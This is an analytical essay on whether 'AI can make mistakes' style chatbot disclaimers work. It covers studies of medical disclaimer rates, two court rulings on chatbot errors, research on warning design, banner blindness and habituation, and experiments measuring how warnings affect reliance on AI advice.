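The paper reports that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match its own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three models were at or near zero, so the average across all four is about 10%. Disclaimers still became less common, but Gemini was adding them fairly often in 2025.

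Later counts don't really conflict with the earlier finding, because they include advice to see a professional, which the earlier study left out. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer. Grok 3 appears in both studies. It gave no disclaimers in the earlier one, and explicit or urgent advice to see a doctor in 89% of its answers in the later one. Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest advice in each answer, so they counted an answer with both "I am not a doctor" and "see your GP" as a referral. Their figures therefore can't show whether the older kind of disclaimer came back.

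In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on low back pain in November 2025. They used a web browser, which is closer to the way patients use the models. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in children with cerebral palsy, tested older models and used a definition close to the strict one.

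| Study | What counted as a disclaimer | Material | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, models of 2025 | A statement that the model is not a medical professional | Written questions | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | Written questions | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | "For reference only; please consult a doctor" or similar | Written questions | 82.8% |
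| Zhang and colleagues | The same | Scans, some with a case history | 28% |
| *Potential and Pitfalls*, GPT-4o only | A statement that the model can't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis | Hip X-rays | 96.9% |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the first study, in which GPT-4o's rate on mammograms fell to zero over 2024. Different model versions, different prompts and a child as the patient may all contribute to the difference. Together, the counts support the claim that the stock sentence "I am an AI, not a doctor" became much rarer in answers to ordinary written health questions, while advice to see a doctor remained common. They do not support the broader claim that chatbots no longer warn patients.

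For a reader judging an answer, whether disclaimers appear on the bad answers matters more than how many there are. The limited evidence suggests that their placement depends on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on answers about images that showed signs of serious disease. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 52% of the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, against 34% of mammograms overall. In the study by Reis and colleagues, referrals became more urgent as the symptoms did. This is sensible, because a mistake about a tumour does more harm than a mistake about a cold, but it means that the warnings reflect the stakes of a question rather than the chance that the answer is wrong.

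*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared disclaimers with potential harm directly, using ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relation to the share that were potentially harmful, though ten cases can't settle much. Zhang and colleagues found that disclaimers were less common where they were more needed. Their models did well on written questions, where 88.4% of individual recommendations were accurate, and poorly on scans, yet disclaimers were about three times as common on the written answers. The scans came from only five cases, which the researchers had picked to be difficult, so the size of the gap means little.

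Both research groups want more warnings. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case and to how likely the user is to misunderstand. Reis and colleagues treat a generic disclaimer or referral as the minimum standard. Neither study tested how these warnings affect readers. The answer text is the one place where a warning can vary, but a disclaimer in every medical answer would be almost as uniform as a footer unless the adapted part carried real information.

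### Why companies choose these positions

Perhaps the strongest reason, and the least discussed, is that a fixed footer is easier to provide than a warning about a particular answer. The footer needs writing only once and is true of every answer, so nobody complains that it is mistaken. A specific warning requires an estimate of whether the answer is wrong, and the available estimates are imperfect. The specific warning imagined earlier, which wrongly marked 9 of every 100 answers, would produce 90,000 needless warnings a day in a product that gave a million answers a day, and users would reasonably complain about them.

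Warnings also discourage use. In O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that dropping disclaimers may be one way for companies to win trust as they compete for users. Pataranutaporn says people will worry less about false medical advice, and "it's increasing the usage". This is an outsider's reading of the companies' motives, but it fits the medical experiment in which people were less willing to use a search engine whose answers began with "I'm not sure". It also fits the complaint of Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, that Google designed AI Overviews for speed, not accuracy.

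There are more innocent explanations for the decline in medical disclaimers. Developers may have decided that better models needed less boilerplate, or training may have removed it without anyone deciding. Among the models that read images, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models are more accurate and also differ in many other ways, so the correlation can't separate these possibilities. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' safety mechanisms are not public and that they can't tie the decline to any particular change. A move from "I am not a doctor" to "see a doctor" would also produce their result, and might be an improvement, since the second sentence gives the reader something to do.

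The third reason, legal protection, has the opposite effect. A company worried about lawsuits has reason to warn users early, often and in writing, whether or not the warnings help anyone spot errors. A general notice under the input box suits this purpose because it lets the company say it warned users in every session, while hardly interrupting them. How well the notice protects the company depends on who is suing and for what.

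### Two rulings that point in different directions

Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated US radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 in what appears to have been the first defamation case over a chatbot's output. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve Walters. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the summary falsely described the complaint as one against Walters for fraud and embezzlement. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

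ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI defeat a Georgia radio host's defamation claim. The judge wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information", as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact.

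OpenAI had more than its disclaimers in its favour. The journalist admitted not believing the output, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists with the disclaimers as a basis for the decision. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) likewise reports that Walters failed to show that the journalist thought it was true. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge found that he could not have done so even if a reader had believed the statement, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). So the case is weak support for the idea that a footer alone defeats a defamation claim. The court did not have to decide a case brought by a private person, where the reader believed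 the answer and had seen no warning.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Relying on that answer, Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within the 90 days, and learned that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

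In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

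In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's reply linked the words "bereavement fares" to the page with the right rule, so the correction was one click from the error. Air Canada pointed this out, but the tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another, or why they should have known that the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. The link did not work as a warning because nothing about it suggested that the sentence around it was doubtful.

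The two cases raised different issues, so they don't show that warnings protect a company in Georgia but not in British Columbia. Walters complained of reputational damage, which depended on whether a reader would take the output as fact. In Moffatt's case, the complaint was about a loss from following the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal had to decide whether following it was reasonable. The decision doesn't mention any notice that the chatbot might be wrong, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether such a notice would have protected the airline. The airline also tried to rely on its tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions, but the tribunal refused to consider it because the airline hadn't supplied the relevant part.

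Both rulings depended partly on what the user believed and had reason to believe. That gives a company a legal motive to put its warning where it can show that users saw it, which terms of use seldom allow. It also suggests that a notice has less legal value where the company invites people to rely on the answer. An airline's chatbot, for example, exists to explain the airline's own rules, so it makes little sense to tell customers to check its answers elsewhere.

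Search results fall somewhere between the two. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Google attaches a general notice to these answers, but this evidently does not protect it from liability in every court.

Legislation has so far been more definite about disclosing AI than about warning of errors. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is already obvious from the circumstances. The information must be clear and distinguishable, and people must receive it no later than their first interaction with the system. A line on the opening screen can meet that requirement. Other parts of the Act address accuracy, mainly for systems classed as high-risk, but Article 50 doesn't require a company to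 mark a doubtful answer or to put "AI can make mistakes" anywhere near one.

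## Why people overlook the warnings

A warning can meet a legal requirement and still not help the person who sees it. Researchers who study warnings on medicines, machinery and household products explain such failures with the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010) describes the model's steps. A source sends a message through a channel, and the recipient has to notice it, pay attention long enough to read it, understand it, believe it, and feel motivated to act. The warning's surroundings, including any nearby text, also matter.

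The table below uses invented rates to track 1,000 people who each received a wrong date from a chatbot with "AI can make mistakes" under the input box.

| Stage | What the reader has to do | Invented share who do it | Readers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Look at the line long enough to read it | 70% | 700 |
| Comprehension | Understand that a mistake can be a plausible wrong date | 90% | 630 |
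| Belief | Think that this answer might be wrong | 60% | 378 |
| Motivation | Care enough about an error to spend a minute on it | 60% | 227 |
| Action | Look the date up | 80% | 181 |

Only 18% of readers end up looking up the date, even though no stage loses more than 40% of the people who reach it. A footer that nobody could miss would raise that to 26%. Keeping the same footer but getting 90% of readers past the belief stage would raise it to 27%. These estimates treat the stages as independent, but real stages are less so. The people who would notice only a bigger footer may also be the least worried, which would make the gain from enlarging it smaller.

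The wording probably causes some of the losses after the attention stage. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends four components: a signal word such as "caution", the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. It also recommends making each one explicit, as in "Severe lung injury can result" rather than "You could be injured". "AI can make mistakes" states only the hazard, and in very vague terms. Google's version adds an instruction to double-check but doesn't specify what to check or where.

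### A small line outside the answer

Large bold print, strong contrast, colour and borders make people more likely to notice a warning, while clutter makes it slower to find. Wogalter and colleagues also conclude that warnings work best close to the hazard in space and time. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were using. A chatbot footer in small, pale type is easy to miss, and it may be half a screen away from the false sentence that is the hazard.

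A warning shown at sign-up appears before the reader has seen any answers, so they have to remember it later while doing something else. A permanent footer doesn't rely on memory, but readers soon stop noticing it.

The footer also competes for attention with the answer, which usually appears a few words at a time. In *High-Cost Banner Blindness*, Burke, Hornof and colleagues review one theory that objects appearing suddenly capture attention whatever a person is doing, and another that attention goes to things resembling what the person is looking for. A growing answer should attract attention under both theories, because it is new and it is what the reader asked for. This is an inference from laboratory displays rather than a finding about chatbots.

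The classic evidence that people miss text in plain view comes from web pages. For the thesis *Banner blindness*, Benway asked people to find specific items on pages where a conspicuous link led to the right place, and they often overlooked it. Whether the link looked like an advertisement made little difference, since people also missed small, plain text. They missed links more often when the links were farther from others on the page, and animation didn't help. *Text Advertising Blindness*, a later eye-tracking study, found the same problem with plain-text advertisements, especially on the right side of the page.

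Burke and colleagues measured where 24 students looked while searching pages of news headlines for a particular one, and paid them more for finding it quickly. Each page had a banner at the top and another in a random row among the headlines. The students looked at a banner in only 11.7% of the trials. In a surprise memory test afterwards, they said they recognised 20.1% of the banners they had been shown and 20.2% of banners that had never appeared. Their overall memory was therefore no better than guessing, although a more sensitive analysis found a slight memory for banners that weren't animated.

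Position mattered most when the students knew the headline's exact wording. In those searches, they looked at the top banner, which was always in the same place, in 10 trials and at the banner among the headlines in 58. When they had to match a headline by its meaning, which required more careful reading, they looked at the top banner in 36 trials and the other banner in 38. People can also perceive things without looking directly at them. Advertisements slowed the exact-wording searches by 0.13 to 0.15 seconds compared with plain grey rectangles.

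Some of this should carry over to chatbots, because the footer has a fixed place outside the text people want to read, and they usually come looking for an answer. But each headline search lasted only two to six seconds, and the students lost money by looking around. Someone reading a long answer has more time to glance at the footer. People may also ignore advertisements because they have learned that ads are seldom useful, and they may not think the same of safety notices.

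Benway found that when one result in a list of search results had a brightly coloured background, people were more likely to choose it, and chose it faster. Unlike the banners, the coloured result was part of the list they were already reading.

### What repetition does to attention

A reader who asks a chatbot ten questions a day sees the same footer about 3,650 times a year. Studies of computer security warnings suggest that attention to a repeated warning can weaken much sooner, an effect called habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans of people looking at repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure and continued to fall with further ones.

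Habituation to warnings also persists from day to day. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) combined brain scans with eye tracking over five days. Attention recovered somewhat after a night without warnings, but not enough to offset the decline over the week, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018). A warning that changed its appearance held attention much better, even with only four variations.

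*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) included a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on mobile devices to test whether people who pay less attention to warnings also heed them less. People heeded the standard warnings substantially less as the weeks went on, but the decline was much slower for warnings that changed their appearance. In *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the BYU Marriott School of Business, part of the researchers' university, reports that people heeded the varying warnings "20 percent more of the time".

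Habituation can spread to warnings people have never seen before. In an online experiment for *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a single security warning and were less likely to follow it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and fatigue didn't explain it. Users might therefore overlook a rare, urgent notice if a chatbot showed it in the same grey type as its everyday footer.

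But people don't ignore every computer warning. *Alice in Warningland* recorded more than 25 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections.

The browser warnings interrupt users, who have to make a choice before continuing, and appear only when the browser has detected a possible problem. A chatbot footer does neither, so its results should be closer to those of the ignored warnings, or worse. The comparison isn't exact, because people in the habituation experiments saw a warning repeatedly, while a footer stays on the screen. But Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar warning can still remind people of a danger without holding their full attention.

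Changing the footer's appearance might regain some attention. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment with alcohol labels in which people learned more about the hazards from several rotating warnings than from one repeated warning. But a chatbot user who noticed a new footer every day still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

### What people notice in a chatbot

How many people notice a chatbot's warning or label depends heavily on its design. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot put ads in its answers and disclosed them with a label modelled on Google's sponsored search results. Of the 60 people who used a version with the label, 27 noticed it, 4 clicked on it, and 29 did neither.

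Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used a much more prominent notice. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom discuss a policy with a chatbot that tried to win them over. One group saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it. Afterwards 97.8% of this group correctly recalled the label, but so did 29.5% of the people who had never seen one. A memory test therefore needs a comparison group, because people may report the label they expect. If the same share of those who missed the real label had guessed that it was there, the true rate of noticing would be

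(97.8 − 29.5) / (100 − 29.5) = 97%.

Nearly everyone noticed the label, yet it had no meaningful effect on persuasion. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and 12.6 without it, probably because people learned nothing new from it: 98% to 99% of every group knew that they were talking to an AI. In a third group, the card also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide this aim, and the shift fell to 6.3 points. A bigger "AI can make mistakes" warning could fail for the same reason, because most people already believe it.

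These studies concern advertising and AI labels, not warnings about accuracy. A search found no studies that used eye tracking or memory tests to measure whether readers notice a chatbot's accuracy footer. The common claim that people don't see the footer is therefore inferred from research on other kinds of notices. The inference is reasonable, but the share of readers who miss the footer could be anywhere from small to very large.

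Todkar's experiment, published in August 2026, varied the position of a disclaimer in short advisory texts about finance, health and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The 52 participants gave 378 usable sets of ratings. They themselves rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

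| Position of the disclaimer | Average influence rating |
|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 3.12 |
| Small, at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold, at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences weren't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that position is unimportant. The largest gap is 0.28 points, with a margin of error of about 0.36 points either way if the ratings are treated as independent. The results are compatible with both no effect of bold type and an effect of more than half a point.

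A more serious problem is that people who had seen no disclaimer (first row) rated its influence at 3.12, above the middle of the scale. They can't have been reporting the effect of a warning. Perhaps they chose a middling number because the question required one, or rated the text as a whole. Whatever the reason, it could also account for most of the 3.26 that the top banner received.

Todkar nevertheless finds evidence "consistent with banner blindness" in the texts about AI, where those with the top banner scored 3.11 and those with no disclaimer scored 3.12. A difference of 0.01 isn't evidence of banner blindness, and 3.12 is also the average for all three subjects, so it may not be the figure for the AI texts. Todkar acknowledges not measuring whether people noticed or read the disclaimers. The banner's red border, which made it most likely to attract attention, was removed after people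 in a pilot test found it distracting. Showing people a paragraph of about a hundred words on its own screen is also a poor test of how they respond to a footer they have seen thousands of times.

### Seeing the warning and carrying on

People can ignore a warning even when they notice it. CybSafe's *Don’t work. Can’t work?* summarises an experiment in which a warning appeared as each of 120 people was about to download a PDF. All of them noticed it, and 81.7% downloaded the file anyway. The researchers blamed frequent exposure and false alarms.

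*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a similar result for AI text. In the study, 669 people wrote about their opinions and then received an AI-written version to edit. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing which version they preferred. Depending on the group, the pop-up described an unwelcome effect of AI (such as making political opinions seem more extreme), a welcome one (such as making the writing clearer), or both. Without a pop-up, people edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs, and none of the pop-ups reliably changed that rate. Forcing people to acknowledge a notice may therefore not be enough to change what they do, although clicking doesn't prove that they read it.

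Several explanations concern what happens in the reader's mind. The evidence for them from chatbots is thin.

| Explanation | Evidence from chatbots | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People focus on finishing their task | What users say about their habits | Eye tracking during web searches |
| Familiarity creates low-effort trust | Research with teenage users | Studies of familiar products |
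| A run of right answers makes the warning look like a false alarm | Inferred | Security warnings |
| People think the warning is for others | Comments on detailed risk information | Not needed for the inference |
| People read the warning as honesty | One quoted comment | Not needed for the inference |

Task focus is probably the least controversial explanation. Some people skip checking to save time, and following a footer that recommends checking would use up some of the time they saved. But the evidence comes from users' accounts of their habits, so the link to the footer is inferred.

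Familiarity with a chatbot can also lead people to overlook its warnings. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites research with teenagers that describes "ambient trust", a comfortable familiarity with a chatbot rather than a conscious judgement that it is right. If someone has never formed the belief that a chatbot is accurate, a warning about its mistakes doesn't contradict anything they think. Wogalter and colleagues, writing about other products, report that people who know a product well tend to notice its warnings less, see less danger in it and comply less often. People are more careful if a product has hurt them or someone they know.

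People often don't find out that a chatbot's wrong answer has hurt them. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. A reader who recognised every error would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting 20 answers in a row without seeing one. If the reader recognised only one error in five, just 2% of the answers would look wrong, and the chance would rise to about 67% (0.98²⁰). About two in three such readers would therefore see the warning on 20 answers without noticing a mistake, and might reasonably conclude that it was a formality.

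The security research supports this idea only indirectly. Schneier on Security's *Too Many Security Warnings Results in Complacency* reproduces the abstract of a study, according to which certificate warnings often appear in harmless situations but can also signal an attack. A browser user who dismisses several of these warnings without harm learns that they can be ignored. Chatbot users would probably learn the same lesson faster, since the warning in the footer accompanies every right answer. Some loss of caution is also justified, because a reader who has checked many answers on a subject and found them right can reasonably check fewer.

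Past experience also helps people decide that a warning is meant for somebody else. Zhou, Tu and colleagues ran an experiment with 500 people in the United States who used AI for health questions in a simulated chatbot. Four of the five groups first read cards about specific risks, with examples, and 383 people wrote down their reactions. One wrote that none of the risks were "of large concern to me personally", but worried about other people. Another dismissed the bad examples because they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, and a third said the AI in the examples was much worse than any they had used. Only a few recognised that a risk might apply to them.

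These comments are direct evidence about chatbots, but not about the footer, because the fifth group, which saw only "AI can make mistakes", wasn't asked for reactions. A vague sentence would probably be even easier to dismiss than a detailed example, though some people objected to the cards because the examples were detailed enough to compare with their own experience.

A warning might even increase trust if people take it as a sign of honesty. One of Todkar's respondents said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which made them more confident in the information. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. The idea is plausible, because an adviser who admits to mistakes can seem more trustworthy than one who doesn't. But one comment doesn't show how common this reaction is, and Todkar doesn't compare trust in the same texts with and without a disclaimer, so the study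 can't show that the disclaimers raised trust. The average trust rating was almost the same for texts about AI (3.84 out of 5) as for texts about finance (3.85), where the only disclaimer was that the text wasn't financial advice.

Finally, some people take a warning seriously and still don't know what to do. Many participants in the health experiment wrote that they should be cautious or verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One thought that the chatbot's unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it". Wogalter and colleagues' advice on explicit instructions applies here. After a medical answer, a reader can act on "Check the dose on the package leaflet", but "double-check responses" doesn't specify which of the answer's twenty claims to look up, or where.

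## What a general warning changes in people's behaviour

Experiments can test whether a warning works when people notice it by making it hard to miss and randomly choosing who sees it. If the people who saw it then behave like those who didn't, small grey type doesn't explain the lack of effect. The few experiments of this kind seem to contradict one another, partly because some measure what people do with an answer and others measure only how much people say they trust AI.

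### Measuring influence and judgement

Several of these experiments follow the same routine. A person answers a question, reads a chatbot's advice, and can then change the answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas and a chatbot suggests 500, staying at 300 gives a weight of 0, moving to 400 gives 0.5, and adopting 500 gives 1. When a question has only two possible answers, each person's weight is either 0 or 1, so the average weight is the share of people who switched.

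The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced a person's answer, but not whether that influence was justified. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) therefore uses three further measures. These count only cases where the advice conflicts with the person's first answer, because otherwise the person doesn't have to choose between the two.

- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of helpful advice that people follow. (LLM stands for large language model.)
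- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of unhelpful advice that people reject.
- The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice, or RLR / (1 − RSR).

The table applies them to four invented people, who each get ten pieces of right advice and ten pieces of wrong advice.

| Person | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | RLR | RSR | ARR |
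|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Distrustful | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Discerning | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The first two people have a ratio of 1 because they follow wrong advice as readily as correct advice. The distrustful person has a higher ratio but rejects seven pieces of correct advice. A warning that only made people suspicious could also raise the ratio, so readers need to interpret the ratio alongside the other two measures.

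### ChatGPT's own warning and medical students

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed three written cases. Every case offered two diagnoses and included signs of both. After choosing one, students received feedback attributed to ChatGPT supporting the other, and they could switch. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent copy of ChatGPT's own warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

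Students switched diagnoses in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The warning was prominent, so inattention doesn't easily explain the similar rates. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The warning may have prompted some extra thought without changing the diagnoses.

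Kıyak and colleagues suggest a "behavioural floor": the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could reduce its influence almost no further. They report an average weight of advice of 0.15, half the 0.30 average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. But because the students had only two options, the 0.15 just restates how often they switched, and the comparison is loose if the earlier studies let people move part of the way towards the advice.

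The students may also have had good reasons to keep their first diagnosis. They had medical training, and each case contained evidence for the diagnosis they had picked, so even someone who trusted ChatGPT a fair amount could reasonably have kept it. A better test of the floor explanation would be to give the same warning to people who trust ChatGPT more, or to use cases in which its advice is clearly right or clearly wrong.

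The title's "fail" is also too strong, because the experiment found no sign of an effect but was too small to rule out a useful one. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of switching with and without the warning, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given a switching rate of 15.3% without the warning, that range corresponds very roughly to rates between 8% and 32% with it. Even a cruder calculation that treats all 558 decisions as independent can't exclude a fall of about five percentage points, or a third of the switches.

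### A reminder attached to every answer

Bo and colleagues tested a general warning on 400 people recruited online in the United States. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many items were in two photographed jars, one with 403 chickpeas and one with 856 jellybeans. After a first attempt, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared right and wrong versions of the logic advice and showed each about half the time. For the jars, the suggested numbers ranged from far too low to far too high, and advice counted as helpful if it was more accurate than the person's own guess.

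Chance decided which of four versions of the advice a person saw:

- The control group saw GPT-4o's answer and explanation.
- The reminder group saw the same text with a fixed sentence at the end, which told them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem because the chatbot might lack context.
- The highlighting group saw red or pink over words to which the model had given a low probability.
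- The implicit-answer group saw an argument or calculation that led to the answer but stopped short of stating it.

For the jars, the results depend on how far someone must move toward the advice to count as relying on it, so the researchers used three thresholds for the weight of advice. Each cell in the table gives relative LLM reliance, relative self-reliance and the appropriate reliance ratio, in that order.

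| Task | Control | Reminder | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 0.66 / 0.44 / 1.17 | 0.71 / 0.56 / 1.62 | 0.52 / 0.62 / 1.35 | 0.58 / 0.63 / 1.54 |
| Jars, weight above 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.15 / 1.07 | 0.91 / 0.22 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 0.23 / 1.20 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 1.18 |
| Jars, weight above 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.39 / 1.32 | 0.74 / 0.47 / 1.38 | 0.80 / 0.42 / 1.37 | 0.45 / 0.55 / 1.01 |
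| Jars, weight above 0.99 | 0.47 / 0.68 / 1.45 | 0.39 / 0.79 / 1.91 | 0.30 / 0.77 / 1.34 | 0.34 / 0.67 / 1.03 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice than the control group did. The resulting ratio of 1.62 is the only one in the table that differs significantly from the control group's. Highlighting and implicit answers also led people to reject more of the wrong advice, but they seem to have rejected more of the right advice too, although the latter increase wasn't statistically significant.

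This difference would matter more with a better chatbot. Suppose the advice that conflicts with people's first answers is right 90% of the time, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment. The share of right decisions would then be

0.9 × RLR + 0.1 × RSR,

which is about 64% for the control group, 70% with the reminder, 59% with implicit answers and 53% with highlighting. In the experiment's even mix of right and wrong advice, highlighting came out slightly ahead of the control group. It would do harm here, because people would have far more right advice to reject.

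In the jar task, the reminder made people more cautious about the advice but no better at telling whether it was helpful. They gave the advice significantly less weight than the control group did. At the strictest threshold, which counted only advice adopted almost entirely, they adopted 21% of the unhelpful advice, compared with 32% in the control group, but also less of the helpful advice (39%, compared with 47%).

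The evidence that the reminder helped on the logic questions is weak. The p-value, the chance of seeing at least that large an improvement if the reminder did nothing, is 0.04. However, the tests appear to be one-sided, because p-values in the paper are around 0.5 for pairs of figures that hardly differ, where a two-sided test would give values near 1. A two-sided test would put the logic result at about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also made many comparisons, and the logic result comes from only two questions. The reminder did not significantly improve people's final answers either. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% after the advice, but perfect decisions about whom to believe would have raised it to 62%.

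A second result points the same way. When people changed a logic answer to match the advice, they became more confident in their answer. The reminder group was the only one in which this increase was significantly smaller when the advice was wrong. Across the four groups, people gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

The reminder also burdened people the least of the three changes. Those who saw it spent about as long on the advice as the control group did. Implicit answers took much longer, with nearly double the relative time on the jars. Highlighting lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was, and of how confident it made them.

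### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Following 44% of the wrong advice instead of 56% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.62, which is well inside the interval for the medical students, so the warning could have had the same effect in both experiments. One result is borderline and the other is imprecise, so any explanation of the difference is provisional.

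The position of the warnings is an unlikely explanation. Bo and colleagues put theirs at the end of the advice, so people might have read it as part of the answer, but the warning shown to the medical students was prominent too.

Wording is a more likely explanation. ChatGPT's sentence starts with the hazard and adds a vague instruction, while the reminder starts with the instruction and gives a reason for it in the first person. The reminder's wording was also new to people, whereas the medical students saw the sentence that ChatGPT displays every day, and those who use ChatGPT may already have grown used to it. This remains a guess, because neither experiment tested the other's wording.

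The kind of task probably matters more, because the same reminder, given to the same people in a single experiment, worked differently on two tasks. Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult outside sources, so "verify" could only mean thinking again. That can help with a logic question, where the text contains everything needed to answer correctly. It helps less with a photograph in which many of the beans are hidden, and not much with a medical case designed to be ambiguous.

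People also differed in how often they followed advice to begin with. The control group on the logic questions followed more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answers, so there was plenty of over-reliance for a warning to reduce. The medical students rarely followed the advice. This fits the floor explanation, that a warning can do little to lower reliance that is already low, though the students' low switching rate doesn't prove that they distrusted ChatGPT.

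Both experiments were short, with three cases in one and four questions in the other, so short exposure can't explain the contrast, but it does limit what they show about ordinary use. Bo and colleagues say that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it, and suggest that it may work best for new users or for tools that people open only occasionally.

Both experiments also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot when Bob Marley's home became a museum usually has no first answer to defend. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out such factual questions because people can't reason their way to the answer. Their result therefore provides little evidence about the situation in which the footer most often appears.

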